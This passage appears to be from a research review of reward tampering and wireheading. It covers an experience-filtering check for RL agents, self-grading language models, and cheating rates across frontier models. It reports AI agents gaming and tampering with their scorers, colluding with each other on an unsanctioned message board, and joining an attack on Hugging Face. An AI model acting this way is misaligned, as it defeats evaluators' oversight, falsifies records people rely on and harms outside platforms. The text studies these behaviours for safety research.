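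Opryshko and colleagues' main method adds a check on what the agent learns from. When a received reward differs enough from the predicted one, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new experience and one without it. It then simulates both, scores them with the current reward model and value estimates, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. This is a practical version of Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which judges changes to itself by its present utility function. Agents with this check performed about as well as the oracle in all seven tasks, though training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks.

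Like the realistic agent, the check will let the agent pursue an exploit if the reward model has already learned to reward it. The initial data without tampering is therefore essential. In the simplest gridworld, 300 training steps on such data were enough for every run to avoid the exploit, while agents trained without this data did no better than ordinary agents.

In the tomato-watering task, the check worked only when the simulation used for scoring tracked the real tomatoes instead of the false appearance created by the bucket. This is the most direct evidence from a trained agent that scoring the true state removes the incentive to falsify observations. But the researchers supplied the simulation, so the agent didn't have to infer the condition of the tomatoes from deceptive observations, and nobody had to find the representation of the tomatoes inside a learned model. In another gridworld,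 the researchers replaced the simulator with a learned model and the check still worked, but that task has no false observations.

### Language-model agents and their scorers

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines whether a language model that grades its own work may come to manipulate the grades. It treats wireheading as the kind of reward hacking in which an agent tampers with its observation channel. When a measure captures their goal badly, designers can improve the measure, but to prevent wireheading they need a system in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

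In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test put a great deal of effort into influencing their scorer and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, draws on six days that two METR staff members and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

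The agents found a general way to cheat within hours. They spent most of their later effort trying to make their results look legitimate, because they mistakenly believed that the scorer would fail anyone who had obviously cheated. The agent that started the message board had decided that it could not solve its task honestly. Ring and Orseau's threshold for tampering is lowest in the same situation, when honest work earns nothing. Greenblatt also found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though they tried to manipulate records that people would read.

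The case shows that capable agents can try to influence a scorer, and can do so over several days. It does not show what difference a utility function over hidden states would have made, because these agents have no explicit utility function. They are trained networks that may pursue the score, a completed task or something less definite. Their written reasoning is better evidence of their motives than their actions alone, but it contains no variable that a designer could replace.

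Cheating is also common in less dramatic tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. The news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives Gray Swan's figures for other models, which range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Low rates are therefore possible without an explicit utility over states, at least in these scenarios. The models differ in too many ways to infer from these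 figures what produces a low rate.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) varied what agents saw while keeping the models the same. It covered 20,111 agents running on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. An agent whose only goal was to pass would do the same, since the teammate's success is evidence that cheating works. But most agents also copied a cheat labeled as rejected, which such an agent would have less reason to do. Some of the copying may be imitation, which no utility function over observations or hidden states would describe well.
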